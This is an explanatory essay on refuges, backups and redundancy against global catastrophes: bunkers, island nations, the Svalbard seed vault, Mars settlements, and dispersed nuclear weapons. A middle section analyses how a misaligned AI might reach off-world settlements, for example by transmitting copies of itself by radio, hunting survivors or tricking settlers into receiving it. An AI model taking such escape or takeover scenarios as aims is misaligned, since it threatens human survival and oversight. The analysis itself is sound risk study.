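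The other benefit Beckstead credits is coordination. After a social collapse, most of the surviving farmers, tools and food would be outside the refuge, but scattered among people who might not be able to work together. A refuge could keep farmers, tools and food in one place, with a group that was already organised. Beckstead thinks isolation and coordination deserve further study, but expects more from preventing pandemics and nuclear war, spreading useful skills and supplies, and learning to expand food production quickly in an emergency.

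### The case for building some anyway

Jebari's paper, which predates Beckstead's, gives a different reason to build refuges. Engineers cannot list every way a complex system might fail, so they add barriers that work whatever the cause. A ship carries lifeboats even though nobody knows what might sink it, and Jebari sees refuges as lifeboats for disasters nobody has thought of. Beckstead replies that the known catastrophes are mostly too small, too large or too slow for refuges to matter much, and that unknown ones will probably be similar. That assumption is a reasonable default, but it rests on fewer than twenty kinds of disaster, several of them speculative.

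Turchin and Green object that even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth considering. They also dispute Beckstead's view that few disasters fall between underkill and overkill. They argue that the probability of a disaster falls quickly as its severity increases, so many otherwise fatal disasters should be only slightly worse than survivable.

For example, suppose that each step up in severity halves the chance of a disaster at least that bad. A refuge that can withstand disasters up to two steps beyond the point that would kill everyone outside then saves humanity in three-quarters of the otherwise fatal cases. This argument works for disasters that come in all sizes, such as asteroid impacts. It is much weaker for a hostile AI, which would be no easier to hide from just because a slightly weaker one was more likely.

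A refuge might also preserve working institutions. Jebari has since argued that refuges could pass on culture and give survivors somewhere to gather, even if many people survived elsewhere. Turchin and Green worry that after a collapse, looting what remained of the old world would be easier than making new goods, so people would lose the skills to make them. They think a large island beyond the reach of looters could keep its universities and industry going, and eventually help resettle the rest of the world. This is speculative, but it gives a fuller account of what coordination might achieve than a plan to store supplies in one place.

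Small islands can offer greater isolation. Turchin and Green look for an island with perhaps 100 to 1,000 people, fertile land, fresh water, energy, a harbour and high ground, thousands of kilometres from large settlements. They prefer one without an airport, because aircraft spread disease. The world has around a million islands, but few meet these criteria. One of the best is the French archipelago of Kerguelen in the southern Indian Ocean, 3,000 km from Réunion. It has about 45 people at a scientific station, 3,000 sheep and no airport.

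Kerguelen also has no large trees. Survivors who ran out of ships and lacked the materials to build more could be stuck on the island forever. A Martian city would have the same problem, but it would be much cheaper to solve in advance on Kerguelen, by storing materials and planting trees.

### Island nations in a pandemic

A whole country has advantages over a bunker or research station, including hospitals, factories and millions of people with different skills. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Boyd and Wilson compared 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people. They left open whether it would be better to prepare part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island.

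Boyd and Wilson's later paper, *Optimizing Island Refuges against Global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combined 14 global indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58. According to the research news site Newswise, Japan and Cuba completed the top five, and the factors included education, military capability, climate vulnerability and health security.

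The score is meant to identify places that could preserve a technological civilisation as well as keep people alive. It can't measure how well they would do so, because nobody has observed a catastrophe of that size, and the ranking depends on how the index weights very different factors. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on resilience to global catastrophes and declined to produce a definitive ranking for this reason. They too found that Australia was named most often as resilient, but they warn that a small group of researchers has written many of the papers about Australia and New Zealand. Boyd also co-wrote the review.

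The 1918–19 influenza pandemic showed how much an island's safety depends on closing its border in time. The disease killed about 19–22% of Western Samoa's population, according to *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005). Turchin and Green report that nearby American Samoa, which had an effective quarantine, had no deaths. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* concludes that strict quarantine delayed or excluded the disease in at least four island jurisdictions. Remoteness alone is unlikely to explain this, since few places in the Pacific delayed or escaped the disease.

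COVID-19 provided a larger test. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) reports that by 18 January 2022, New Zealand had recorded 1.1 deaths per 100,000 people and Australia 10.6, compared with 255 in the United States. But Trinidad and Tobago, also among Boyd and Wilson's ten leading candidates, had recorded 228. Its estimated death rate, which includes unreported deaths, was higher than the US rate.

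Across many countries, islands still did better on average. Jehn and colleagues report 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere, even though the islands generally had weaker health security. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, which may help explain why studies of border closures have reached different conclusions. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* cites one study that found no evidence in favour of closing international borders but did find a strong association between national lockdowns and slower spread.

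Places with land borders could also serve as refuges. Baum and Adams studied two, China and Western Australia, which both kept the virus at very low levels for long periods. By January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, compared with about 8,000 in New South Wales. Its mines kept exporting throughout, so Baum and Adams call it an "open" refuge, one that keeps some contact with the outside world. China was also an open refuge, although it had the world's longest land border and was where the pandemic began.

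The much more infectious Omicron variant strained these refuges at about the same time. Western Australia slightly relaxed its border rules in February 2022, cases rose, and it opened fully in March. By then, the policy had given most residents time to get vaccinated. China imposed severe lockdowns, including one in Shanghai that caused food shortages, before abandoning its policy that December. A sufficiently infectious disease could therefore be a common cause of failure for many island refuges, even with oceans between them.

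COVID-19 was also a mild test of island refuges because ships kept bringing supplies, so it didn't show whether they could survive without trade. In a much deadlier pandemic, people would have more reason to enforce a quarantine, but foreign factories and shipping lines might stop working. Jehn and colleagues expect that even Australia and New Zealand would struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertiliser.

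### The seeds from Aleppo

Researchers have rebuilt a crop collection using seeds from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, though nobody has yet had to rebuild a society from a refuge. The vault opened in 2008 inside a mountain on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. It stores duplicate seeds from genebanks around the world at −18 °C, and the surrounding permafrost would help keep them cold if the power failed. Each genebank still owns the seeds it deposits, and only that genebank may withdraw them.

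One depositor was the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), whose main genebank was near Aleppo, Syria. Its collection included wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas and their wild relatives, many of them adapted to heat and drought. By the time the Syrian civil war made it impossible to run the genebank normally, ICARDA had sent copies of about 116,000 samples to Svalbard.

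In 2015 ICARDA made the first withdrawal from the vault, of about 38,000 samples. Its staff planted them in Lebanon and Morocco, harvested new seed and built up working collections there. In 2017 they returned about 15,000 regrown samples to Svalbard. They made further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019, and continued to send back regrown seed.

The backup worked because the war in Syria could not reach a mountain in the Arctic. In the redundancy formula, the war counts as a local disaster, so one distant copy was enough. A second genebank in Aleppo would have been nearly useless, however well its staff looked after it.

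ICARDA also had time to rebuild its supply. A sample typically contains only a few hundred seeds, too few to supply breeders and refill the stores, so the staff had to grow new ones over many seasons. They could do this in batches because frozen seeds stay viable for decades, whereas a submarine crew with three months of food could not wait many seasons.

The recovery also depended on help from outside, including scientists, aircraft, money and two countries where ICARDA could farm in peace. A worldwide collapse might leave the seeds intact but out of reach. Jehn and colleagues list the vault among the facilities that countries rely on but cannot easily reach or restore after a catastrophe. Turchin and Green consider Spitsbergen too accessible to be an ideal refuge for people, but easy access let ICARDA collect its seeds when it needed them. The extra copies also added no danger, since nobody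 can do much harm with lentil seeds.

### Matching the refuge to the threat

Different disasters call for different refuges. In a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, temperatures would fall most in the far north. The Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states, and its large oceans would moderate the cold. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, think people on some southern islands might survive and help restart civilisation. Iceland is less suitable than its pandemic score suggests, because temperatures that far north would drop severely. Australia has plenty of food, but its alliance with the United States could make it a target.

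An asteroid could strike anywhere, so no one can know in advance which countries would be safe. It would probably hit an ocean, and the resulting tsunami could devastate a low-lying island that was otherwise a good refuge. Researchers disagree about how large such waves would be. Turchin and Green recommend building refuges more than about 100 metres above sea level.

They also suggest combining refuges. Submarines and bunkers offer good protection from short, intense disasters, while islands are better for long, milder ones. A submarine crew could stay underwater through the worst of a disaster, then dock at a remote island stocked with supplies in advance. This would help little against an AI determined and able to find every survivor, but people on a remote island might outlast a malfunctioning drone army that ran out of fuel.

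The table compares four kinds of refuge. The bunker is assumed to have permanent residents and years of supplies, and the submarine is assumed to be already at sea.

| Threat | Staffed bunker | Submarine | Large island nation | Seed vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Protects against fallout and looters; must feed its residents until harvests recover | Can survive the attack, but food runs out after a few months | Good prospects in the south if it grows enough food; imported fuel and medicine are weak points | Preserves crops for replanting, including varieties suited to colder conditions |
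| Pandemic | Strong protection if residents were inside before the disease spread | Isolates the crew until they need supplies | Strong protection if borders close in time; a very infectious disease may still get in | Little direct help; useful if farming collapses |
| Asteroid | Can protect against heat and debris away from the impact; needs food for the dark years | Can avoid some surface effects, but needs a harbour afterwards | Depends on where the asteroid lands; high ground protects against tsunamis | Preserves crops if the vault survives and people can reach it |
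| Misaligned AI | Little protection if the AI searches for survivors | May hide a crew for a while | May escape a limited malfunction, but not a determined attack | Does not protect people; could help survivors farm again |

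## Whether distance protects against AI

The best-known objection to Mars as a protection from AI dates from 2012, when Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, visited Musk's rocket factory. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk told him that going to Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

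In Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025), Hassabis recalls asking what would happen if AI was the thing that went wrong. He argued that Mars would be no help, because if people could get there "it would obviously be easy for an AI to get there", perhaps through their communication systems. Isaacson does not mention this argument about Mars. Business Insider, summarising a New York Times story, says Musk's plan would work if AI did not make the trip too.

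Accounts differ on how Musk took this. The investor Peter Thiel said in an interview excerpted in *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) that Musk needed until 2024 to process it. In a July 2026 post quoted in Basenor's *Musk on Mars*, Musk wrote that he had "always known" that dangers from Earth would threaten Mars too. He claims only that a Martian city would make survival more likely. But in 2023 he still saw AI as a reason to hurry. He told Isaacson that getting to Mars had become "far more pressing", and wondered how long people had to build a colony there before an AI apocalypse.

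### Why one AI could reach every settlement

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord objected that the case for spreading out assumes settlements fail independently. Disease, war and tyranny can spread from one planet to another, so these risks are partly correlated. He called the risk from unaligned AI "almost completely correlated", a description he otherwise gave only to vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Misaligned AI therefore belongs in the common-cause term of the redundancy formula.

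Musk replies that the journey is hard. Basenor includes a rogue AI among the threats that the six-month voyage and rare launch dates would hold back. The argument works for a virus, which has to travel with a person or cargo, but software can travel by radio. If a complete copy of an AI model takes up one terabyte, a link carrying 100 megabits a second could send it to Mars in about 22 hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about three months, half as long as the voyage, and would not have to wait for a launch date.

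The copy would need computers to run on when it arrived. Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people could not divert much of its 19.5 megawatts to a data centre without endangering its crops or air. But a few racks of AI chips use well under a megawatt, so a power shortage might limit the number of copies without keeping AI out altogether.

Settlers may also find AI already there when they arrive, because some plans for space deliberately break the condition that AI must not make the trip. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, expects robots to build the settlement before any people arrive, and to rely on central computers in satellites instead of each carrying a highly capable AI (Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*). *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports that Musk expects this to happen within five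 years. By October 2026, he was suggesting that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*).

Central computing would be efficient, but it would give settlements a shared weakness. If robots on the Moon and Mars ran on the same system, one flaw or intruder could disable the air supply in both places. Cutting the radio link would not remove a flaw from software the settlers had brought with them. Using different software on each world would help, but a thousand people busy growing food and repairing machines could hardly write all of their own. They would probably use what Earth used.

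An AI could also react to what people did, whereas an asteroid is no more likely to hit Mars because people have moved there. An AI trying to eliminate people, perhaps because they might build a rival to it, would look for them wherever they went. It could try again if its first attack failed, and after defeating Earth it would have Earth's factories to use against everyone else. The destruction of one site would then make the destruction of the next more likely, so the risks to the sites would not be independent.

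### Settlements that cut themselves off

*Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes Ord's claim that AI risk is almost completely correlated across planets. The essay is mainly a response to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that settling space would reduce extinction risk enough to give humanity a very long future. Its central point about AI is that software can't be transmitted to a planet unless someone there receives it. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from its civilisation for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others might leave to preserve humanity. Many of them would try hard to prevent contact with other planets, and only a few would have to succeed for humanity to survive.

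The essay concedes that this isolation would probably be imperfect. Even twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligent AI might be extremely good at tricking people into tuning in. The essay suggests that some settlements could use their own superintelligent AIs to block communication. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and still survive for a long time.

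Neither suggestion is very convincing for settlements in the solar system. A settlement that builds a superintelligence to keep another one out has to solve the problem Earth failed to solve, and it becomes one more place where an AI could go wrong. Giving up technology would be fatal on Mars, where people need machines to breathe. One commenter on the essay similarly doubts that people could live on another planet without technology at least as advanced as today's.

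Simple isolation is more plausible, but only for a settlement that no longer needs Earth. As long as it imports medicines, chips or software, it has to stay in contact with its suppliers. Another commenter replies that a colony could be useful before it was fully independent if it could outlast a nuclear winter or pandemic and then send people back. That is true of disasters that end, but an AI that had taken over Earth might still be there when the colony's supplies ran out.

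Isolation also does not prevent a physical attack. A commenter points out that a killer probe needs no recipient, and that sending one a long way is much easier than sending a human colony. The essay's author answers that the settlers might see it coming, and that an attacker projecting force over such distances could be at a disadvantage. The author adds that most scholars who find the offence-defence balance a useful concept think it tends to favour defence on Earth. But these scholars study wars between states, and an AI that had already defeated everyone on Earth would have far more resources than a small colony that depended on sealed buildings for its air. The same commenter notes that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so distance within the solar system would not delay an attack for long.

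The author thinks that an AI would need strange motives to attack hermits elsewhere in the solar system. The commenter agrees that many misaligned AIs would not bother to hunt down every last person, but argues that the same reasoning applies on Earth. An AI with no reason to attack a colony on Pluto might also have no reason to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. If it did have a reason, such as turning all available matter into computers, it could eventually go to Pluto for the same reason. On this view, distance adds little protection for people who are already harmless and out of the way.

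Distance would help most if an AI caused great destruction without pursuing any lasting goal. For example, if a malfunctioning military system started a war that killed everyone on Earth and left nothing that could launch a rocket, an independent city on Mars could survive and later resettle Earth. The outcome would be much worse if the AI kept control of Earth, even if it ignored Mars. People would still exist, but if they could never return or expand, humanity would have lost most of its future, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

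Musk has also proposed keeping copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (Миронов, 2026) reports that he named loss of control over AI among the threats, along with natural disasters and world war. An archive might well survive an AI catastrophe, since it needs no air or food and poses no threat to anyone. It could help people rebuild if some were alive and free to do so. Survivors on Earth who had lost modern technology would have trouble reading an archive on the Moon, so copies in ordinary buildings on Earth would probably be more useful to them.

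### Running and hiding

Settlers who expected pursuit might try to outrun it. Suppose they leave at speed v, and a faster probe follows T years later at speed u. The probe catches them after a further

vT / (u − v)

years. If the settlers travel at 1% of the speed of light and have a 50-year head start, a probe at 1.1% needs another 500 years to catch them. At 2% it needs 50 years, and at 10% less than six. The settlers would therefore have to predict how fast a superintelligent AI could make a probe go, using engineering that nobody had yet invented when they left. They would also lose their lead if they ever stopped to found a colony.

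A cold object drifting without power might be easier to hide, because it could look like one of many asteroids. A ship full of people could not stay cold, because everything that kept them alive would give off heat. It would be especially visible while its engines were running. Turyshev's settlement would have to shed nearly all of its 19.5 megawatts as heat, day and night. An AI that had taken over Earth might not need a telescope, since launch records, messages and supply orders would show where most colonies were.

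Either strategy would be expensive, and even if it worked, the survivors could not go back. A hidden colony could not easily found others without revealing itself, so its people might escape the AI and still die out centuries later in an ordinary accident. The colony models depend on survivors resettling empty sites, which fugitives could rarely risk.

### What imperfect correlation is worth

Ord's phrase "almost completely" leaves some room for protection. Let h be the chance that an AI which destroys Earth is also willing and able to destroy every settlement. If it isn't, suppose each settlement is still lost with probability x, independently of the others. By the redundancy formula, the chance that at least one of N settlements survives is then

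(1 − h)(1 − x^N)

If h is 80% and x is 50%, one settlement has a 10% chance of surviving. With two, the chance that at least one survives is 15%, and with ten it is just under 20%. No number of settlements can raise it above 20%. The argument that only a few hermits need to succeed holds up well for the second kind of loss, because ten settlements are very unlikely to all be lost separately. But adding settlements does not reduce h, and most of the dispute between Ord and the essay is about how large h is.

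Even a small chance of survival can matter if the danger is large. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth this century, and a settlement has a 5% chance of surviving that. The settlement reduces the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point. Suppose also that an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth, and the settlement has a 90% chance of surviving that. The settlement then reduces the risk of extinction from AI by more than 5,000 times as much as the risk from asteroids, even though it is far more likely to survive an asteroid.

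This is the best case for Musk's modest claim that Mars improves the odds, but it doesn't make Mars a good way to reduce the risk from AI. In the example, any measure that made the AI catastrophe one-twentieth less likely would protect future generations as much as the settlement would, and would also protect everyone on Earth. Safety research, limits on dangerous systems or better security at AI companies could start immediately, and each would need to achieve only that small reduction to match the settlement.

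### Which will come first

All of these estimates assume that a settlement exists when the AI goes wrong. The astronomer Michael Garrett argued in 2024 that AI is likely to mature faster than a civilisation can learn to live on several planets. If so, AI would usually mature before a settlement existed to serve as a backup. Humanity's progress so far fits this argument, though humanity is the only example anyone can study.

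Shane Legg, also a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be able to do the mental tasks that people can typically do. SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Prioritizes Lunar 'Self-Growing City' Over Mars Project, Musk Says*. If SpaceX meets its target and Legg's forecast is right, AI will probably match ordinary human thinking within ten months of the company's first lunar landing.

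Other researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. This is a much more demanding milestone than Legg's, so the two forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest. Neither is a forecast of catastrophe, because an AI could reach either milestone and remain under human control, or a less general system could cause a disaster earlier.

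Even Erdil's date is early compared with the settlement plans. Musk estimates that a city on Mars will take more than 20 years, which means 2046 or later, and Turyshev would not date an independent population at all. Musk's own forecasts for AI widen the gap. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten. By his dates, humans would lose control at about the time the Moon city was ready, and at least a decade before the Mars city was. He considers "amazing abundance" the most likely result, but still sees some risk.

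The dates forecast for AGI and for Mars settlement could both be wrong, though their records differ. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, Hassabis says that Legg predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and that "we're pretty much on track". Musk's dates for Mars have kept slipping. As recently as 2025, he was aiming to launch five uncrewed ships there in 2026, according to Scientific American. One AGI forecast that has held up so far does not prove much about the next few years, but there is little reason to expect Mars settlement to happen before AGI.

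A late settlement might still help if the danger from AI lasted a long time. The first very capable systems might be safe, but later ones might not be, as more companies and governments built them. Suppose the danger is spread evenly from 2030 to 2060, and a settlement becomes independent in 2050 with a 10% chance of surviving an AI catastrophe. The settlement would remove about 3% of the total risk.

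AI could also bring the settlement forward. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reports that Hassabis has said AGI would let people begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030. AI might well help deliver better factories and landing systems decades early, although children in Martian gravity would still take as long to grow up. But a city that AI designed, built and maintained would be a poor refuge from that AI, because residents would depend on it for their air.

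## Nuclear weapons kept dispersed to survive an attack

A government with nuclear weapons wants to protect them from attack while also keeping people safe from them. An enemy that could destroy them all in one surprise attack might be tempted to try, so the government spreads them over many places. But every additional bomber, base or submarine is another place where an accident, a thief or a disobedient officer could cause a catastrophe.

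Specialists call this the always/never problem. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado defines it as the requirement that nuclear weapons always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorisation. Scott Sagan's definition also covers accidents. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he says the US military had to be able to retaliate even after a catastrophic nuclear attack, without ever having a serious accident while it stood ready to do so.

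Dispersal helps ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when ordered, but it usually makes it harder to ensure that they are never used by accident or without authorization. Bombers kept in the air can't be destroyed on the runway, but they may crash. Submarines are hard for an enemy to find, but their own government may also have trouble contacting them. Weapons spread over many bases need many more guards. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Wrong Deterrence* says that Russian commanders kept their weapons dispersed and on high alert because missiles from US submarines could reach Moscow in ten minutes. This made the weapons harder to secure against thieves and corrupt guards.

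### The airborne alert

In 1958 General Thomas Power, the head of the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), began regular flights of bombers carrying nuclear weapons. These bombers could still retaliate if a Soviet attack destroyed SAC's airfields. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), the main phase of the programme, Operation Chrome Dome, ran from 1961 to 1968. B-52 crews flew 24-hour missions, some to the Mediterranean and others around Canada. During some periods, twelve armed bombers were always in the air. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, SAC flew up to 75 such missions a day. Power had announced the programme publicly because it could deter the Soviet Union only if Soviet leaders knew about it.

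Five of these bombers crashed. SAC flew about 25,000 missions, a rough estimate that assumes twelve a day from 1961 to 1965 and four a day after it scaled the programme back. That is one crash for every 5,000 missions. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in a year is 58% with twelve bombers always in the air and 25% with four.

A change in weapon design made crashes more dangerous. Crews had kept the nuclear material in earlier weapons separate from the high explosives until they needed it, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons with the nuclear material already inside. These weapons were ready for immediate use, but a crash could set off the high explosives and scatter plutonium, or possibly cause a nuclear explosion.

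### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, within a week of Power's announcement, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. According to declassified reports described in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the breakup pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, as the crew would have done in a real attack. The bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence as it fell. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

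The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped early and it was not close to exploding. But the impact turned its safety switch to "armed", and only damage to the switch's electrical contacts kept the switch from working. The crash had defeated the same device that kept the first bomb from exploding. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

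On 17 January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast. Three of the bomber's four bombs fell on land. Plutonium escaped from the damaged ones, and more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. The fourth bomb fell into the Mediterranean, where the US Navy searched with more than 30 ships and recovered it after 80 days.

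The last crash happened on 21 January 1968 near Thule, a US air base in Greenland, after the crew of a B-52 put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. The cabin filled with smoke, the crew bailed out, and the aircraft hit the sea ice. All four bombs on board broke apart and scattered plutonium. The United States eventually removed about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated snow, ice and water.

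SAC ended the airborne alert the next day. Senior defence officials had been trying to stop it for several years, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), and the Thule accident gave them an opportunity. By then the flights were less necessary, because the United States had better early warning and many more Minuteman missiles. The accidents had also damaged relations with allies. After Palomares, Spain refused to let nuclear-armed aircraft cross its territory again. After Thule, Denmark, which governed Greenland and had a policy against nuclear weapons, insisted that the United States consult it before flying or storing nuclear weapons there.

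### Coded locks and two-person rules

A safety switch can prevent an accident but does little to stop someone who deliberately turns it. In October 1961 Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended two protections against deliberate misuse: a "two-man rule", under which nobody could have access to a weapon alone, and a coded control that would keep a weapon from working without authorisation (National Security Archive, 2022). Engineers developed the coded controls, later known as permissive action links, for weapons stationed overseas. SAC's bombers also gained a separate cockpit switch, so that a second crew member had to confirm the decision to release a bomb.

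These protections affect readiness differently. Two officers on a submarine can follow a two-person rule even if they have lost contact with everyone else. A coded lock protects better against a disloyal crew, but someone has to send them the code. If an attack kills the people who hold the code or cuts their communications, the crew can't use the weapon even if it survives. This is a serious drawback for a force whose purpose is to retaliate after such an attack.

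The armed services objected to other safety measures for similar reasons. For many shipboard weapons, the Navy required a removable part that the local commander held until it was time to fire. But according to a history by the former Sandia official William Stevens, this was "intolerable" on submarine-launched missiles because it would have made them slower to use. A later safety review found that one knowledgeable crew member could have launched a Polaris submarine missile without permission. Civilian officials thought the Navy's proposed changes were inadequate and required further ones, which cost millions of dollars.

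Power wrote in 1959 that safety had to be balanced against reliability and quick reaction. Pride also played a part. When Sandia staff called some of their safety devices "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off.

A government can give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, as President Eisenhower did in some circumstances in the 1950s. The weapons then remain usable if the country's leaders die, but more people can start a nuclear war. Arceneaux argues that giving lower-level commanders this authority early in a crisis endangers stability. Press (2019) warns in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that countries with vulnerable command systems may take risky steps to protect their arsenals during a crisis. An attack on communications, even one meant only to win a conventional war, could therefore weaken control over nuclear weapons.

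### How extra protection can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In response, Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in *Risk Analysis*, described three ways that more guards could make the facilities less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces long passages from the paper.

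An extra component can itself create a common-cause failure. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine, which can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop but can also explode or start a fire that destroys them all. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. Suppose also that the aircraft can fly on one engine, and that each engine has probability f of failing during a flight. With n engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

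1 − (1 − 0.4f)^n + (0.6f)^n

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine destroys the aircraft. The last is the chance that all the engines stop without destroying it. An f of 10% is far too high for a real engine but makes the effect easy to see. At that value, the chance of a crash is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four, so two engines are the safest choice.

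Each additional engine, like each planet in Toby Ord's model, adds a chance of destroying all the others. A third engine would still reduce the chance of a crash if failures rarely spread. If 5% of them did, the chance would be 1.9% with two engines, 1.6% with three and 2.0% with four.

The airborne alert included a backup that could fail at the same time as the system it backed up. Thule's radar was meant to warn of a Soviet missile attack, and Unredacted reports that a B-52 flew over it around the clock. If an attack silenced the station, the bomber's crew could tell SAC. But if the bomber that crashed onto the ice about 12 km from the base had hit the station instead, SAC would have lost contact with both at once and might well have thought that an attack had begun.

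Sagan's next mechanism is "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. Guards can do this because, unlike engines, they are aware of each other. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* gives an example from before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas. Counterterrorism teams in San Diego and Washington each thought the other was monitoring the future gunman's emails to a suspected terrorist, so neither did.

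Suppose a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and any one guard who succeeds is enough. Sagan's model takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn finds it more plausible to multiply their effectiveness by 0.85 instead, and also tries a milder factor of 0.95. The formulas give these chances of stopping the attack:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points for each added guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
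|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's model, six guards are useless, which is hard to believe when so many facilities employ far more. Under Bunn's assumptions, adding a few guards helps considerably, and the main question is how many can be added before the benefit runs out. Guards may even become more effective in larger groups. Some at US nuclear plants have said they would probably run from terrorists because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win.

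The third danger is that people take greater risks because they have a backup. Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had warned about the cold. Their managers withdrew their objections to the launch after an official reminded them of the second O-ring, but the cold affected both.

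Safety mechanisms may also have encouraged the military to take more risks with nuclear weapons. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate before a sealed-pit weapon could detonate. That confidence probably made it easier to put such weapons on continuous airborne alert. At Goldsboro, a single crash later took one bomb through most of its arming sequence.

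### The guard as a possible thief

Guards sometimes become the accomplices Sagan warned about. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear facilities. After death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, her security service brought in extra personnel. Two of her guards, one newly added, then assassinated her.

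The two guards acted together, so a rule requiring two people would not have stopped them. Such conspiracies made up about a tenth of the crimes in one database. Even two loyal employees may not be enough. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families to force the managers to cooperate.

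Bunn adds that hiring guards in a hurry can mean weaker background checks and less training. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a version of this, assuming that the ability to supervise guards did not grow with their number. Security improved at first, then declined as infiltrators got in, and administrators made it worse by hiring still more guards. Shirking made the decline steeper. Extra risk-taking caused no decline by itself but left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The result depends on the assumption about supervision, so the simulation does not show how often this happens at real facilities.

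Other researchers think the case against redundancy can be overstated. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that a backup generally reduces the chance of failure, even when failures are not independent. Yellman (2006) argued that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis* had overemphasised redundancy's pitfalls. Sagan's paper also stops short of recommending against more guards. A facility can benefit from them if it screens and supervises new guards as carefully as existing ones, gives each a definite job, and does not relax other precautions because it has a larger force.

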